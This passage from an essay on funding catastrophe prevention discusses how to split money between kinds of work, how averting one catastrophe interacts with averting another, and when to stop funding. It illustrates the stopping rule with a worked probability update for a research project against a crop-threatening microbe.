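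Most funders should support both kinds of work, because the best projects of either kind run out. A funder should keep moving money to whichever kind would save more lives with the next dollar, until both would save the same number.

Martin and Pindyck (2015) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if averting each one would be worth its cost when considered alone. For example, a society might be able to afford any one of five projects that each cost 15% of national income, but all five together would take three-quarters of it. Averting one catastrophe also changes the value of averting another. According to an American Economic Association summary, a society that had escaped climate change would be somewhat less willing to pay for asteroid defence. These effects matter little for a $100 million programme,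 but they would matter for Jones's 15.8% of GDP.

### When to stop

A funder should decide in advance what would end the programme, because stopping will be harder once people's jobs depend on the money. A few years without a famine are a poor reason to stop, because a famine with a probability of 1 in 1,000 over 20 years would probably not have happened yet, whatever the researchers did.

A better reason not to spend more would be strong evidence that the risk is too low to justify it. If another $100 million would remove 1% of the risk, the threshold at the official price is about 1 in 1.4 million. If the money would remove less, the threshold is higher. Jones's model also has a threshold, and under his main assumptions a country should spend nothing on a risk of 0.1%. A study meant to guide the regulator should end when no likely result could change the decision, such as when the company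 has abandoned the microbe. The funder should also stop any project that helps careless rivals more than it helps anyone protect the harvest.

The hardest case is research that simply makes no progress. The funder gave the biologists a 20% chance of finding a treatment. Suppose that if a treatment is possible, they have an 80% chance of an early success within three years, and that otherwise they have none. If three years pass without one, the chance that they will ever find a treatment falls to

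(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 4.8%

The share of the risk that another $100 million would remove falls with it, from 1% to about 0.24%. At the biologists' estimate of 1 in 100,000, saving each life would now cost about $4.2 million. That is still within the official price, but emergency food stores would save a life for $50,000, so the money should go there. A funder who used only the official price as a test would keep funding the research.
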